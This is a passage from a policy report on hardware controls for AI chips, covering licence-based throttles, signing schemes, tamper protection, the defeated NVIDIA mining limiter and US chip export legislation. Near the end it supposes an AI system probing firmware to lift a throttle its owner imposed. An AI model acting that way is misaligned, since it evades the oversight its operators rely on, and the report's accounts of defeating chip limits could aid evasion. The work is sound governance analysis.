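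The preferred design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the guarantee processor on the accelerator's main data path. A modified network card could fill this role, which would let outside engineers add the system to existing servers without knowing much about the accelerator's internal design.

The power to change the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, depending on how the device is set up. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from *k* out of *n* parties to approve a change. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones, and an update could change who can approve later updates.

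*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the report, describes a basic arrangement between states. Every approving state must sign new rules, so each has a veto. Each set of rules expires after about three months, so owners can't keep old rules by refusing an update. If the states can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones to prevent every device from locking down.

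Extensions create a loophole because a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly helping to sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. The report's suggested remedies include requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips attest to their firmware version, and keeping the signing keys in devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions.

This arrangement would be slow in an emergency. If the states agreed today to throttle all AI chips, an owner who had just installed an update with the old rules could keep operating under them for almost three months. The states could shorten the lifetime of later updates, but that would not affect the one already installed.

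### Limits on links between chips

Large training runs depend on fast connections between many accelerators, so a rule could restrict the connections instead of the chips. Petrie and Aarne describe how to do this with encryption. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips need to exchange data. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority to approve the list, then encrypts its outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. The authority can also limit how much data the chips exchange or for how long. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power.

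A cap on the number of linked chips limits the size of a training run without slowing the individual accelerators. A limit on bandwidth does slow them. Suppose a training job spends 80 per cent of each step computing and 20 per cent exchanging results, and the authority cuts bandwidth to a tenth. If communication time rises in proportion, each step takes

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8$$

times as long, and training falls to 36 per cent of its normal speed. An agent whose model fits on one accelerator would lose no speed, because it doesn't use the links. These limits therefore suit training better than inference.

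### From an off-switch to a throttle

A few proposals include a way to slow a chip down instead of stopping it.

| Design | What the chip does without a valid licence or after a signal | Does the design include slowing? |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, security module | Stops | No |
| Petrie, firmware licence | Halts when the allowance reaches zero | No |
| Petrie, embedded off-switches | Loses essential operations | No |
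| flexHEG | Locks down or falls back on basic rules | Yes, as an option |
| Ma and Forzani, on-chip throttles | Slows by a chosen amount after a signal | Yes, but without a licence |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a chip shut down or slow severely once it has used up its licensed budget of operations. It cites Petrie's firmware design for this, though in that design the chip halts rather than slows.

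A metered allowance can also limit a chip's average speed. If an issuer grants $A$ units of work every $T$ days, and the owner has no licences saved up, the average rate can't exceed $A/T$. Halving the allowance would halve the metered work the chip can do. But the chip could run at full speed for half the period and then stop, so people would have no more time to follow a fast agent while it was running.

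*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a similar budget for AI agents. An online authority periodically signs a licence with a budget and an expiry date. A hardware limit caps the budget that any licence can grant. The chip deducts each inference from the budget immediately, without contacting the authority, but the authority can reduce the budget only when it issues a new licence.

The effect of a usage limit depends heavily on the unit it is measured in. Decode for a single user needs about one operation per byte, while an H200 can perform 206, so an allowance that lasts one day at the chip's peak arithmetic speed would last a decode job more than 200 days. Even if wasted arithmetic raised the figure to 8 operations per byte, the allowance would last almost four weeks. A limit on operations could therefore halve a training run while barely affecting an agent that writes text.

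Counting clock cycles is better, but an owner who expected to lose the licence could still stretch it by lowering the clock speed. At 780 megahertz, Petrie's 10¹⁵ cycles would last almost 15 days instead of 5.8, and decoding short answers loses little speed. A licence that expires on a fixed date avoids this, but the chip then needs a real-time clock that the owner can't tamper with.

Another option is for the chip to slow down after its licence expires. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal set of rules that "partially throttles accelerator performance" and that nobody could revoke. They see it mainly as a protection for owners, who would keep some computing power whatever the authorities decided. The minimum speed is hard to choose, because a high one weakens the authorities' control and a very low one is almost as bad for owners as a shutdown. Since nobody could force owners to update the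 minimal rules, any security flaw in them might be permanent.

Petrie and colleagues also describe basic rules that would allow any computation on a small enough cluster. This would protect ordinary users, but it would be a poor throttle for an agent, which could keep running at full speed on a few chips.

None of these designs specifies how the chip would slow down. A firmware licence could probably impose a low clock limit, but that would hardly slow some decode jobs. Ma and Forzani offer a more effective method, which is to restrict the chip's memory system. They simulated several such restrictions on an A100, including some on its L2 cache, a small, fast memory between the cores and the main memory. Raising the delay in reaching this cache to eight times normal slowed decode by 80 per cent and prefill by only 3 per cent. Cutting the usable cache to an eighth slowed prefill by 80 per cent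 and decode by 3 per cent.

Each of the four recommended controls would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells to the chip. After the deepest cuts, prefill settled at its new speed within about 80,000 clock cycles, or less than 60 microseconds on an A100. Most of the graphics and scientific programs tested slowed far less than the language models.

The effect on long-running agents is less certain. The cache delay slowed attention, the part of decode that rereads earlier text, much less than the rest of decode. Attention took up only a small share of the time in the simulations, which used texts of up to 4,096 tokens. An agent with a much longer history would spend a larger share of its time on attention and might slow by less than 80 per cent.

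Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect a threat. They consider a signed signal from a trusted authority as one option, but an owner might block the signal. A licence could solve that problem if the chip ran slowly by default and reached full speed only with a valid one. Ma and Forzani don't describe combining the two proposals in this way.

An issuer could also renew only some licences. With Petrie's firmware design, a regulator could renew the licences for half of a company's chips and let the others stop. The company's capacity would fall by half, but the remaining chips would run at full speed, so the effect would be closer to a cap on the number of copies than to a throttle. None of the proposals describes partial renewal as an emergency measure.

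### How long a withheld licence takes to work

Suppose that every licence lasts $T$ days, that licences expire evenly across the fleet, and that the issuer stops renewing them. At that moment, a randomly chosen chip is equally likely to have any amount of time left between zero and $T$. After $t$ days, the share of chips still running is

$$1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

and the average time left at the start is

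$$\int_0^T x \cdot \frac{1}{T}\,dx = \frac{T}{2}$$

The average chip runs for $T/2$ more days and the last chip for $T$ days. With three-month licences, half the fleet is still running after 45 days. A willing operator can throttle a site in about 12 minutes.

Total output falls even later if the fleet has spare capacity. A service that runs at 70 per cent of capacity loses no output until 30 per cent of its chips have stopped, which takes 27 days with 90-day licences. A training run would be disrupted sooner, because a single chip stopping would interrupt the whole run. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, a licence would expire about every 13 minutes. The operator could avoid interruptions for a while by moving the run to the chips with the most time left on their licences.

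Unused licences add further delay. If every chip had one saved, all these times would grow by $T$. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

Shorter licences would let the issuer stop chips sooner, but they would also make accidental shutdowns more likely. A chip would stop whether the issuer deliberately refused to renew its licence or a fault in the network or at the issuer prevented renewal. If licences last $T$ days and owners renew only at the last moment, an outage of $d$ days stops a share $d/T$ of the fleet before it ends, or all of it if $d$ is longer than $T$.

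| Licence length | Average chip stops after | Last chip stops after | Share stopped by a one-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 100 per cent |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100 per cent |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14 per cent |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3 per cent |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1 per cent |

Early renewal protects owners from outages but also delays a deliberate stop. If owners replace each $T$-day licence halfway through its life, every chip has at least $T/2$ days left, so no shorter outage stops a chip. However, a deliberate refusal to renew also has no effect for the first $T/2$ days, and the average chip runs for $3T/4$ days after the refusal.

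Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore communications or, in an emergency, carry the licences by hand on a storage device. For sites cut off from the internet for security, Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way links that let licences in but no data out. These links would not work for the embedded off-switches, which have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers before they can receive a licence.

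Short licences would be safer if chips slowed down when their licences expired instead of halting. Suppose that licences last one day, the fleet runs at 70 per cent of capacity, requests can move freely between chips, and an outage stops renewals for a day. If expired chips halt, the fleet loses about 35 per cent of that day's output. If they fall to half speed, the loss is only about 6 per cent, because the unexpired chips can take on most of the work. An issuer could then accept daily licences, which would be too risky if expired chips shut down completely. The drawback is a weaker response to a real threat, because the chips would never stop.

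Even a one-day licence would take 12 hours on average to slow a chip. Licences could enforce a lasting restriction on an unwilling operator, but they would be too slow for the first minutes or hours of an incident.

### Prototypes, costs and chips already sold

Work on these mechanisms has not gone far beyond designs and simulations. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but without a working prototype. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani reported simulations, not tests on a manufactured chip. Some of the necessary parts already exist. CNAS points out that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses them to check that chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

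The published estimates of how long each approach would take vary widely:

| Approach | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Firmware licence (Petrie) | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, and possibly in use within a year |
| Security module (CNAS) | 18 months to 4 years of development |
| flexHEG added to existing servers or firmware (Petrie and Aarne) | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
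| flexHEG built into new accelerators (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development |

The last estimate is that changing the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become uncompetitive. If a manufacturer began work at the end of 2026, the new chips would take over between about autumn 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

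They estimate that a major outside research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large AI data centre. They suggest, as a rough guide, that operators would accept devices that add no more than 1 or 2 per cent to costs in ordinary circumstances, or 5 per cent if regulations required them. They think 20 per cent might be acceptable with strong political support.

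Chips already sold are harder to restrict, because nobody can add Petrie's security blocks or Ma and Forzani's cache controls to a finished chip. Firmware is easier to change, and Petrie infers from NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 has the security features a firmware licence needs. However, it isn't clear how much of the chip's secure memory is free, and the manufacturer would have to write and sign the new firmware.

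Owners would also have to install the update, which would add a restriction and offer them no obvious benefit. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and that manufacturers could tie it to the warranty. Those measures might work on a large cloud company, but they would put little pressure on someone who had smuggled chips or no longer needed the manufacturer. An owner could also install the update on most chips and claim to have lost the rest.

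O'Gara and colleagues point out that with each year of delay, manufacturers produce ever more chips without these mechanisms. A new licensing scheme would at first cover only a small share of the world's computing power. Its coverage would grow as owners replaced their chips, but the older ones would still work.

### Stolen keys, abuse by the issuer and single points of failure

Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could produce unlimited licences. To prevent this, Petrie mainly proposes dividing the power to sign among several organisations and keeping each key in a specialised secure device. If a licence needs $k$ signatures from $n$ issuers, a thief needs $k$ keys. But if $n - k + 1$ issuers refuse to sign or lose their keys, nobody can get a licence. With five issuers and three required signatures, a thief must steal three keys to forge a licence, and any three issuers can block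 one by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make forgery harder but would let any one issuer stop every chip.

Replacing a stolen key could be difficult. In the embedded off-switch design, the public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so the issuer can't change it after manufacture. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from any one theft. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace the regulator's public key through an update, but the manufacturer's own signing key then becomes another target, because a thief could use it to sign firmware with no licence check.

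Losing a key could be as serious as having it stolen. If someone destroyed every copy, chips would stop as their licences ran out and could never restart. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, although each extra copy also increases the risk of theft.

An issuer might also abuse its power, for example by withholding licences from a political opponent or a commercial rival. Petrie's firmware paper advises against letting manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because they might grant licences to avoid bad publicity. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a government agency with this power could misuse it and would attract attackers. They cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave US agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls and never caught on, partly because of privacy concerns.

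The flexHEG designers propose that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip. No single government could then shut down a company, because the company could get a licence from another. But this would make an emergency stop harder, since every state would have to refuse. If the chip instead needed a licence from every state, any one of them could stop it, with or without good reason. No choice of how many licences to require gives strong protection against both unjustified shutdowns and failed emergency stops.

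The designers also suggest limiting the mechanisms to specialised AI chips, publishing the designs so that outsiders can look for back doors, and guaranteeing some basic computing power. With that guarantee, a slower mode would be more acceptable to owners than an off-switch, because an issuer who abused it could do less harm. The designers admit that such basic rules would be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices.

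Technical failures are a separate risk. Ansari criticises the flexHEG design for enforcing limits through one guarantee processor, which creates a single point of failure. Petrie's thousands of blocks avoid that weakness, but Ansari notes that they are spread over the chip with no single boundary protecting them. Ansari suggests adapted performance counters where operators cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher.

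Even a very reliable mechanism would cause trouble in a large cluster. If each chip wrongly stopped once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have almost three false stops a day, and each could interrupt a training run. If an affected chip slowed down instead of stopping, the run would continue, but only at that chip's pace until the operator replaced it.

All these designs also assume that the owner can't physically alter the chip to remove the check. Petrie concedes that the firmware version is open to physical attack, but hopes these attacks would be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

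## How well limits that bind the owner have held

A licence check binds a chip's owner only as long as the owner can't remove it. Nobody has yet tested an on-chip throttle for AI against a determined owner, but manufacturers have sold other chips with limits that many customers wanted to lift. NVIDIA put such a limit on its gaming cards in 2021, and cryptocurrency miners who used the cards had a daily financial reason to remove it.

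### Signed firmware and tamper protection

Manufacturers usually rely on signed firmware to stop owners from replacing a limit. The manufacturer signs each firmware version with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. During secure boot, a small fixed program checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece before running it, and so on. If someone changes even one bit, the signature no longer matches and the chip does not run the code.

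An owner would need one of three things to delete a speed limit from signed firmware: the manufacturer's key, a mistake in code that the manufacturer has signed, or a way to alter the chip itself. The signature proves only who approved a file, so a signed file could lack the limit.

O'Gara and colleagues classify hardware protections against physical alteration by what they achieve. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not for all. Tamper-evident hardware doesn't prevent an attack, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that one has happened. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the response can go as far as permanent self-destruction. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for hardware that no relevant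 attacker has the means to alter, so whether a chip is tamper-proof can depend on who owns it.

Tamper protection is common in small devices. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a security textbook, lists bank cards, phone SIMs and the chips in printer cartridges. An AI accelerator is much harder to protect because its enclosure has to let out the heat from hundreds of watts of power and let in fast connections to other chips. Each opening is a possible weak point. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* finds little evidence so far that tamper-proofing works in practice.

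Sensors that detect intrusion also need electricity, which a chip in a warehouse or a lorry doesn't have. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries, or enclosures whose tiny manufacturing irregularities generate the chip's key. Damage to such an enclosure would destroy the key even with the power off. But a sealed enclosure also keeps out the owner's repair staff.

### What different opponents could manage

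CNAS classifies the settings in which a chip might operate as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. O'Gara and colleagues describe a covert attacker as one who will spend a lot to defeat a mechanism but wants to avoid being caught, while an open attacker doesn't care who finds out. Ansari grades attackers by their resources. The table uses Ansari's grades and adds a careless owner as the mildest case.

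| Opponent | What it could probably manage | What might stop or expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless owner | Leaving outdated firmware in place | A chip that refuses to run old versions |
| Company that wants to avoid costs but keep its suppliers | Attacks through software, including on flaws in the licence check | Signed firmware and secure start-up |
| Well-funded group in a country that tolerates it | Physical attacks on selected chips, with equipment on general sale | Tamper-resistant hardware that makes the attack cost more than compliance |
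| State with chip laboratories | Altering individual chips, or corrupting a whole production run before delivery | Inspections, tamper evidence and checks on the supply chain |

Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle deal with the company, since chips such as the H100 already have signed firmware. But the H100's security features exist mainly to keep cloud tenants apart. They do not protect the chip from someone with physical access to it, and CNAS says the same of commercial security features in general.

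Petrie's embedded off-switch is meant to bind the owner, but Ansari doubts it would hold against the better-funded groups. The design puts thousands of security blocks on the chip and allows about 40,000 transistors for each. Ansari considers that tight, because bank cards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to keep attackers from learning secrets or causing errors from outside. The blocks take up so little of the chip that there is room for larger ones, but somebody would have to design and test them.

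A state could alter a single chip, but Ansari argues that it is implausible for one to alter thousands individually. O'Gara and colleagues mention press reports from November 2023 that give some reason not to rely on this. The reports described assembly lines that converted gaming cards for AI work in data centres. Those lines apparently rearranged components and didn't edit circuits inside a chip, which is far more delicate work, but they show that people will rework hardware in bulk if it is profitable enough.

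No current standard certifies a chip against such an opponent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware, was not written explicitly with states in mind. The paper estimates that developing protection against them will take 18 months to 4 years. CNAS gave the same range in January 2024, so such protection seems no closer after two and a half years of interest.

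### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards faster than NVIDIA could make them. Mining Ethereum meant computing enormous numbers of hashes, short codes derived from data, and gaming cards were good at it. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at half speed, a limit intended to leave more cards for gamers, and that professional miners could buy a separate product.

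NVIDIA's mining limiter is the closest precedent for an on-chip throttle that the chip's owner can't lift. It slowed chips without stopping them, was meant to bind the hardware's buyers, and relied on signed software. NVIDIA described the limiter's defence as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*.

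NVIDIA was the first to break the GeForce RTX 3060's anti-mining limiter. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, the company released a test driver that lacked part of the limiter. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted the driver because it was genuine and properly signed. NVIDIA said it had included internal development code by accident, and withdrew the driver. By then people had copies, which would work indefinitely because the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows and most industrial miners used Linux.

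NVIDIA's second version closed that gap on new cards. Smith (2021) reported in May, in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle*, that the revised firmware would not work with any driver older than a set version. NVIDIA also extended the limiter to three more models, under the label Lite Hash Rate, but only on newly made cards.

| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed, as a share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
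| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | About 50 per cent |
| Mid-March 2021 | NVIDIA's mistaken driver | Up to 100 per cent on some RTX 3060s |
| Late May 2021 | New cards go on sale with the second version | About 50 per cent |
| August 2021 | Miners partly defeat the limiter | Up to 70 per cent |
| May 2022 | Miners fully defeat it on at least some models | Up to 100 per cent |
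| October 2022 | NVIDIA removes it | 100 per cent |

The August date comes from Wccftech. By 19 May 2022, miners had partly or fully defeated all three versions, according to Harmer (2022) in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*. The second version therefore held for two to three months before miners partly bypassed it, and for about a year before they defeated it completely. Results still differed between cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions RTX 3060 owners who gained nothing.

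NVIDIA removed the limiter because it no longer had a purpose once Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. On 13 October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that NVIDIA's latest driver no longer contained the limiter, although the release notes didn't mention the change. In a test reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), the speed of an RTX 3080 Ti mining a closely related currency rose from 75 million hashes a second to more than 103 million.

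Many miners called the limiter pointless, but even when partly defeated, it reduced a card's mining output by 30 per cent for about nine months. A throttle can therefore still slow the work after an owner has partly defeated it, unlike an off-switch, which does nothing once defeated.

The limiter's task was also harder than a licence's would be, because it had to recognise mining without slowing games. Smith thought Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because it depends on memory speed and reads memory almost entirely at random. AI work is more varied. Ansari cites classifiers that identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. A licence that covers everything the chip does avoids this problem, so Petrie, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, expects it to be simpler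 to build than the mining limiter.

It would still have the problem that defeated the first version. Engineers need unrestricted firmware to develop and repair chips, and if the manufacturer signs a copy that chips on sale will accept, releasing it by mistake can do as much harm as a stolen key. The usual precaution is to sign development versions with a different key. An expiry date on every signed version would limit the damage further. CNAS's proposed security module would partly do this, because it would force owners to install repairs. NVIDIA could not force repairs on cards it had already sold.

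### Chips made slower for export

In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA's A100 ran at exactly 600, so the company responded with the A800, which ran at 400 according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. NVIDIA said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Euronews, 2022). HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* compared the restriction to the mining limiter and noted that the chip's other main specifications were virtually the same as the A100's.

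There seems to be no public report of an owner restoring the missing speed. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because an owner who had managed it would have had good reason to keep quiet, whereas a miner who beat the gaming limiter could advertise it to thousands of customers.

Owners also had little to gain. Take the training job from earlier, which spends 80 per cent of each step computing and 20 per cent exchanging results. At two-thirds of the normal bandwidth, each step takes

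$$0.8 + 0.2 \times \frac{600}{400} = 1.1$$

times as long, so training runs at 91 per cent of its normal speed. A buyer could make up the loss by adding about a tenth more chips.

As far as anyone knows, the limit on the chip held, but the US government ended the arrangement after about a year. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the criteria for restricted chips that the limit was built to satisfy (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Fortune (2023) reports that the change took effect at once for the A800 and its successor, the H800, and that Chinese companies had more than $5 billion of orders outstanding for the next year.

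Any limit fixed at the factory carries the risk that policy will change and the limit can't follow. US policy kept changing, and by April 2026 the Commerce Department had again revised how it reviewed licences for certain exports to China and Macau, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes. An emergency throttle would need a setting that someone can change after sale, and attackers could target whatever mechanism changes it. Because the A800's limit was fixed, its record is weak evidence of how well an adjustable limit would hold.

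### Features sold under licence

Intel On Demand let owners of certain fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors pay for a licence to activate functions that were present in the chip but switched off. According to TechSpot, these included circuits for moving, compressing and encrypting data. The ordinary processor cores worked without a licence.

Intel's pay-to-unlock scheme didn't last either. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the next generation, Xeon 6, left it out, and on 10 November 2025 Intel archived the project's public software. Press reports attribute its end to customers' dislike of the idea and mention no security failure. According to TechRadar, buyers generally expect a chip they pay for to come with everything in it enabled. Fifteen years earlier, they had rejected a similar Intel scheme for a cheap desktop processor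 just as firmly.

An early design for AI chips resembled Intel On Demand. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU would fall to 1 per cent of its computing performance when its licence ran out. RAND pointed to this similarity and called Intel On Demand commercially viable. Intel has since dropped the scheme, even though it locked only optional extras. An AI chip without a valid licence would lose nearly all its performance, so manufacturers would probably not adopt such licensing to please customers, and a government would have to require it.

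Intel On Demand shows that a large manufacturer can build licence checks into server chips and ship them. But customers who wanted the extra functions could simply pay for them, so it doesn't show how well the checks would withstand a serious attack.

### Attestation when the owner has the machine

An outsider who can't enter a data centre might rely on remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement, to confirm that a throttle is in place. That statement can be trusted only while the chip's signing key stays secret.

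In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that physical access could defeat this kind of protection. CyberInsider reports that they extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors and subverted the attestation process, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. AMD responded that month in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because physical attacks were outside what the product was designed to resist. Intel and AMD had sold these features to protect a tenant's data in a cloud company's building, which is a different job from checking up on the building's owner.

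Accelerators probably share the weakness. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for highly secure AI systems, notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the protected part of the server's main processor to verify code. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* names NVIDIA's system alongside Intel's and AMD's. Outsiders also can't easily judge how strong NVIDIA's part is because the system is proprietary and very complex, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains.

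An owner who spends less than $1,000 might therefore be able to send a regulator a validly signed report of a throttle that doesn't exist. This is worse in one respect than the failure of the mining limiter, which NVIDIA could read about in the press, because a forged report gives the regulator no reason to look further.

The finding is less of a problem for limits that don't depend on a secret in the chip, such as Petrie's off-switch blocks. But an issuer that wanted proof of how an owner had used the last licence would still have to trust attestation.

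### From gaming cards to data centres

Miners had several advantages in getting round limits that a data centre operator would lack. Anyone who found a way round the mining limiter could offer it to a huge number of card owners, who risked little by trying it. O'Gara and colleagues count only a handful of frontier AI companies, each using a large number of advanced chips. Such a company depends on its supplier for repairs, updates and the next generation of hardware. It also has employees who might report it and buildings that an inspector can visit.

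Inspection works well against large-scale cheating. If an owner has altered a share $p$ of its chips, an inspector who examines $n$ of them at random finds at least one with a probability of about

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and the owner has altered 500 of them. An inspector who examines 60 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only the eight chips in one server, the chance is less than 5 per cent. Random checks would therefore protect a limit on large training runs much better than a limit on a few dangerous agents. These figures assume that every altered chip shows evidence of the change and that the inspector knows about every chip on the site.

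CNAS considers tamper evidence a possible substitute for tamper-proofing where inspectors can make occasional visits, and Ansari recommends the same approach, by analogy with international nuclear inspections. This approach relies on the owner's fear of being caught, so it might not deter an owner who expects to gain a decisive advantage before the next visit.

The rapid replacement of AI chips also helps limits hold. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years and that a new generation arrives every two. If each generation fixes the known weaknesses of the last, attackers have to start again. NVIDIA's limiter offers some evidence for this, since revised cards undid the effect of the company's mistake for new buyers.

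Owners of AI accelerators, however, could gain far more from removing a limit than miners did. Smith put the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at about $5 a day, so the limiter cost its owner roughly $2.50 a day. If a company owns $10 billion worth of accelerators that last three years, a throttle that halves their output wastes about $4.6 million of the purchase price a day. Miners worked for a year to recover a few dollars a day per card. A company could hire a laboratory to defeat the throttle, and a state that thought its security depended on those chips might spend whatever was needed.

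### Whether days or weeks would be enough

The mining limiter had to hold for years to be effective. An emergency throttle might need to hold only until people understood what an AI system was doing, and OpenAI's procedure allows 30 minutes for the first decision. By that measure, even the limiter's first version, which lasted less than three weeks, seems to have held more than long enough.

The comparison flatters the throttle, because an owner need not wait for the emergency. Let $H$ be the time it takes to find a way round a limit, $L$ the head start an attacker had before the emergency, and $R$ the time needed to apply the method to enough chips. Once the throttle takes effect, it holds for about

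$$\max(0,\ H - L) + R$$

An owner who bought the chips a year earlier could have spent that year studying one of them. With $L$ larger than $H$, the outcome depends on $R$. A software method spreads across a fleet in minutes or hours, while altering each chip by hand takes far longer. If 20 technicians each needed an hour per chip, they would need three weeks of work around the clock to unlock 10,000 chips, but only about an hour to unlock a server of eight.

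Defenders can also use the time before an emergency to find weaknesses in a limit. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of today's AI chips. A limit that nobody had attacked before the emergency would be the least trustworthy kind. The mining limiter's second version was better because the first had failed in public.

A limit that works by withholding licences may need to hold for more than a few weeks. Suppose the owner starts trying to bypass the limit on the day the issuer refuses to renew, and succeeds after 21 days. If licences last 90 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, only 23 per cent of the chips will have stopped by then, and the rest never will. With one-day licences, the whole fleet would stop within a day and stay stopped for about 20 more. A limit that can hold only briefly therefore needs short licences, which increase the risk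 of accidental shutdowns.

Who is trying to lift the throttle matters more than any of these figures. If the owner wants the limit and an AI system is trying to remove it, the system can't open an enclosure or attach equipment to a board unless it persuades a person to help. The limit then has to withstand software attacks for a few hours or days. Signed firmware is a reasonable defence, provided that the AI can't reach the signing keys and no unrestricted version is in circulation. A capable AI could search for flaws faster than hobbyists did in 2021, so the limit may not hold for as long as the miners' timetable suggests. Even so, a temporary limit is most useful in this case, because the owner can use the time to do something permanent, such as disconnecting the servers or moving the model's weights to storage that the system can't reach.

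If the owner resists, nobody on the site will take those steps. The throttle gives outsiders a few weeks to negotiate, inspect or cut off supplies, and less if the owner has prepared. A few weeks might be enough against a company that would lose its suppliers. A state that had planned for the throttle could return a small group of chips to full speed within hours, and nothing in the record so far suggests that a limit on the chip alone would stop it.

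## Governments, manufacturers and the dispute over remote control of chips

The United States has come close to requiring built-in checks on exported AI chips. In 2025, a Senate bill called for officials to study ways of changing how a smuggled chip works. By mid-2026, the proposal had narrowed to location checks, which NVIDIA was already offering.

### The Chip Security Act in 2025

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had been moved, reached a different user or been tampered with.

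The bill's second part, which came closer to throttling, called for the Commerce and Defense departments to assess further mechanisms within a year. These included "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The latter phrase is broad enough to cover anything from a lower clock speed to a complete shutdown. The bill never uses the word "throttling", but the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts it among the mechanisms to be studied.

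If Commerce judged a mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years of finishing the assessment. The 2025 bill could therefore have led to a compulsory throttle on exported chips about three years after becoming law. The bill was aimed at smugglers rather than dangerous models, but every exported chip would have needed the mechanism because nobody can tell in advance which chips will be smuggled.

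### How the bill changed in the House

That August, a draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) kept the location check but gave Commerce a year to require it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version on 26 March 2026. In *UNANIMOUS*, the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, gave the vote as 42 to 0. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

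Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the March version of the bill with the 2025 original. Two deadlines had doubled, to one year for the first requirement and two years for the study of further mechanisms. Commerce "may" now require those mechanisms, whereas the original used "shall". Rehman attributes the changes to industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, but presents this as an assumption. Rehman also objects to the bill's "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

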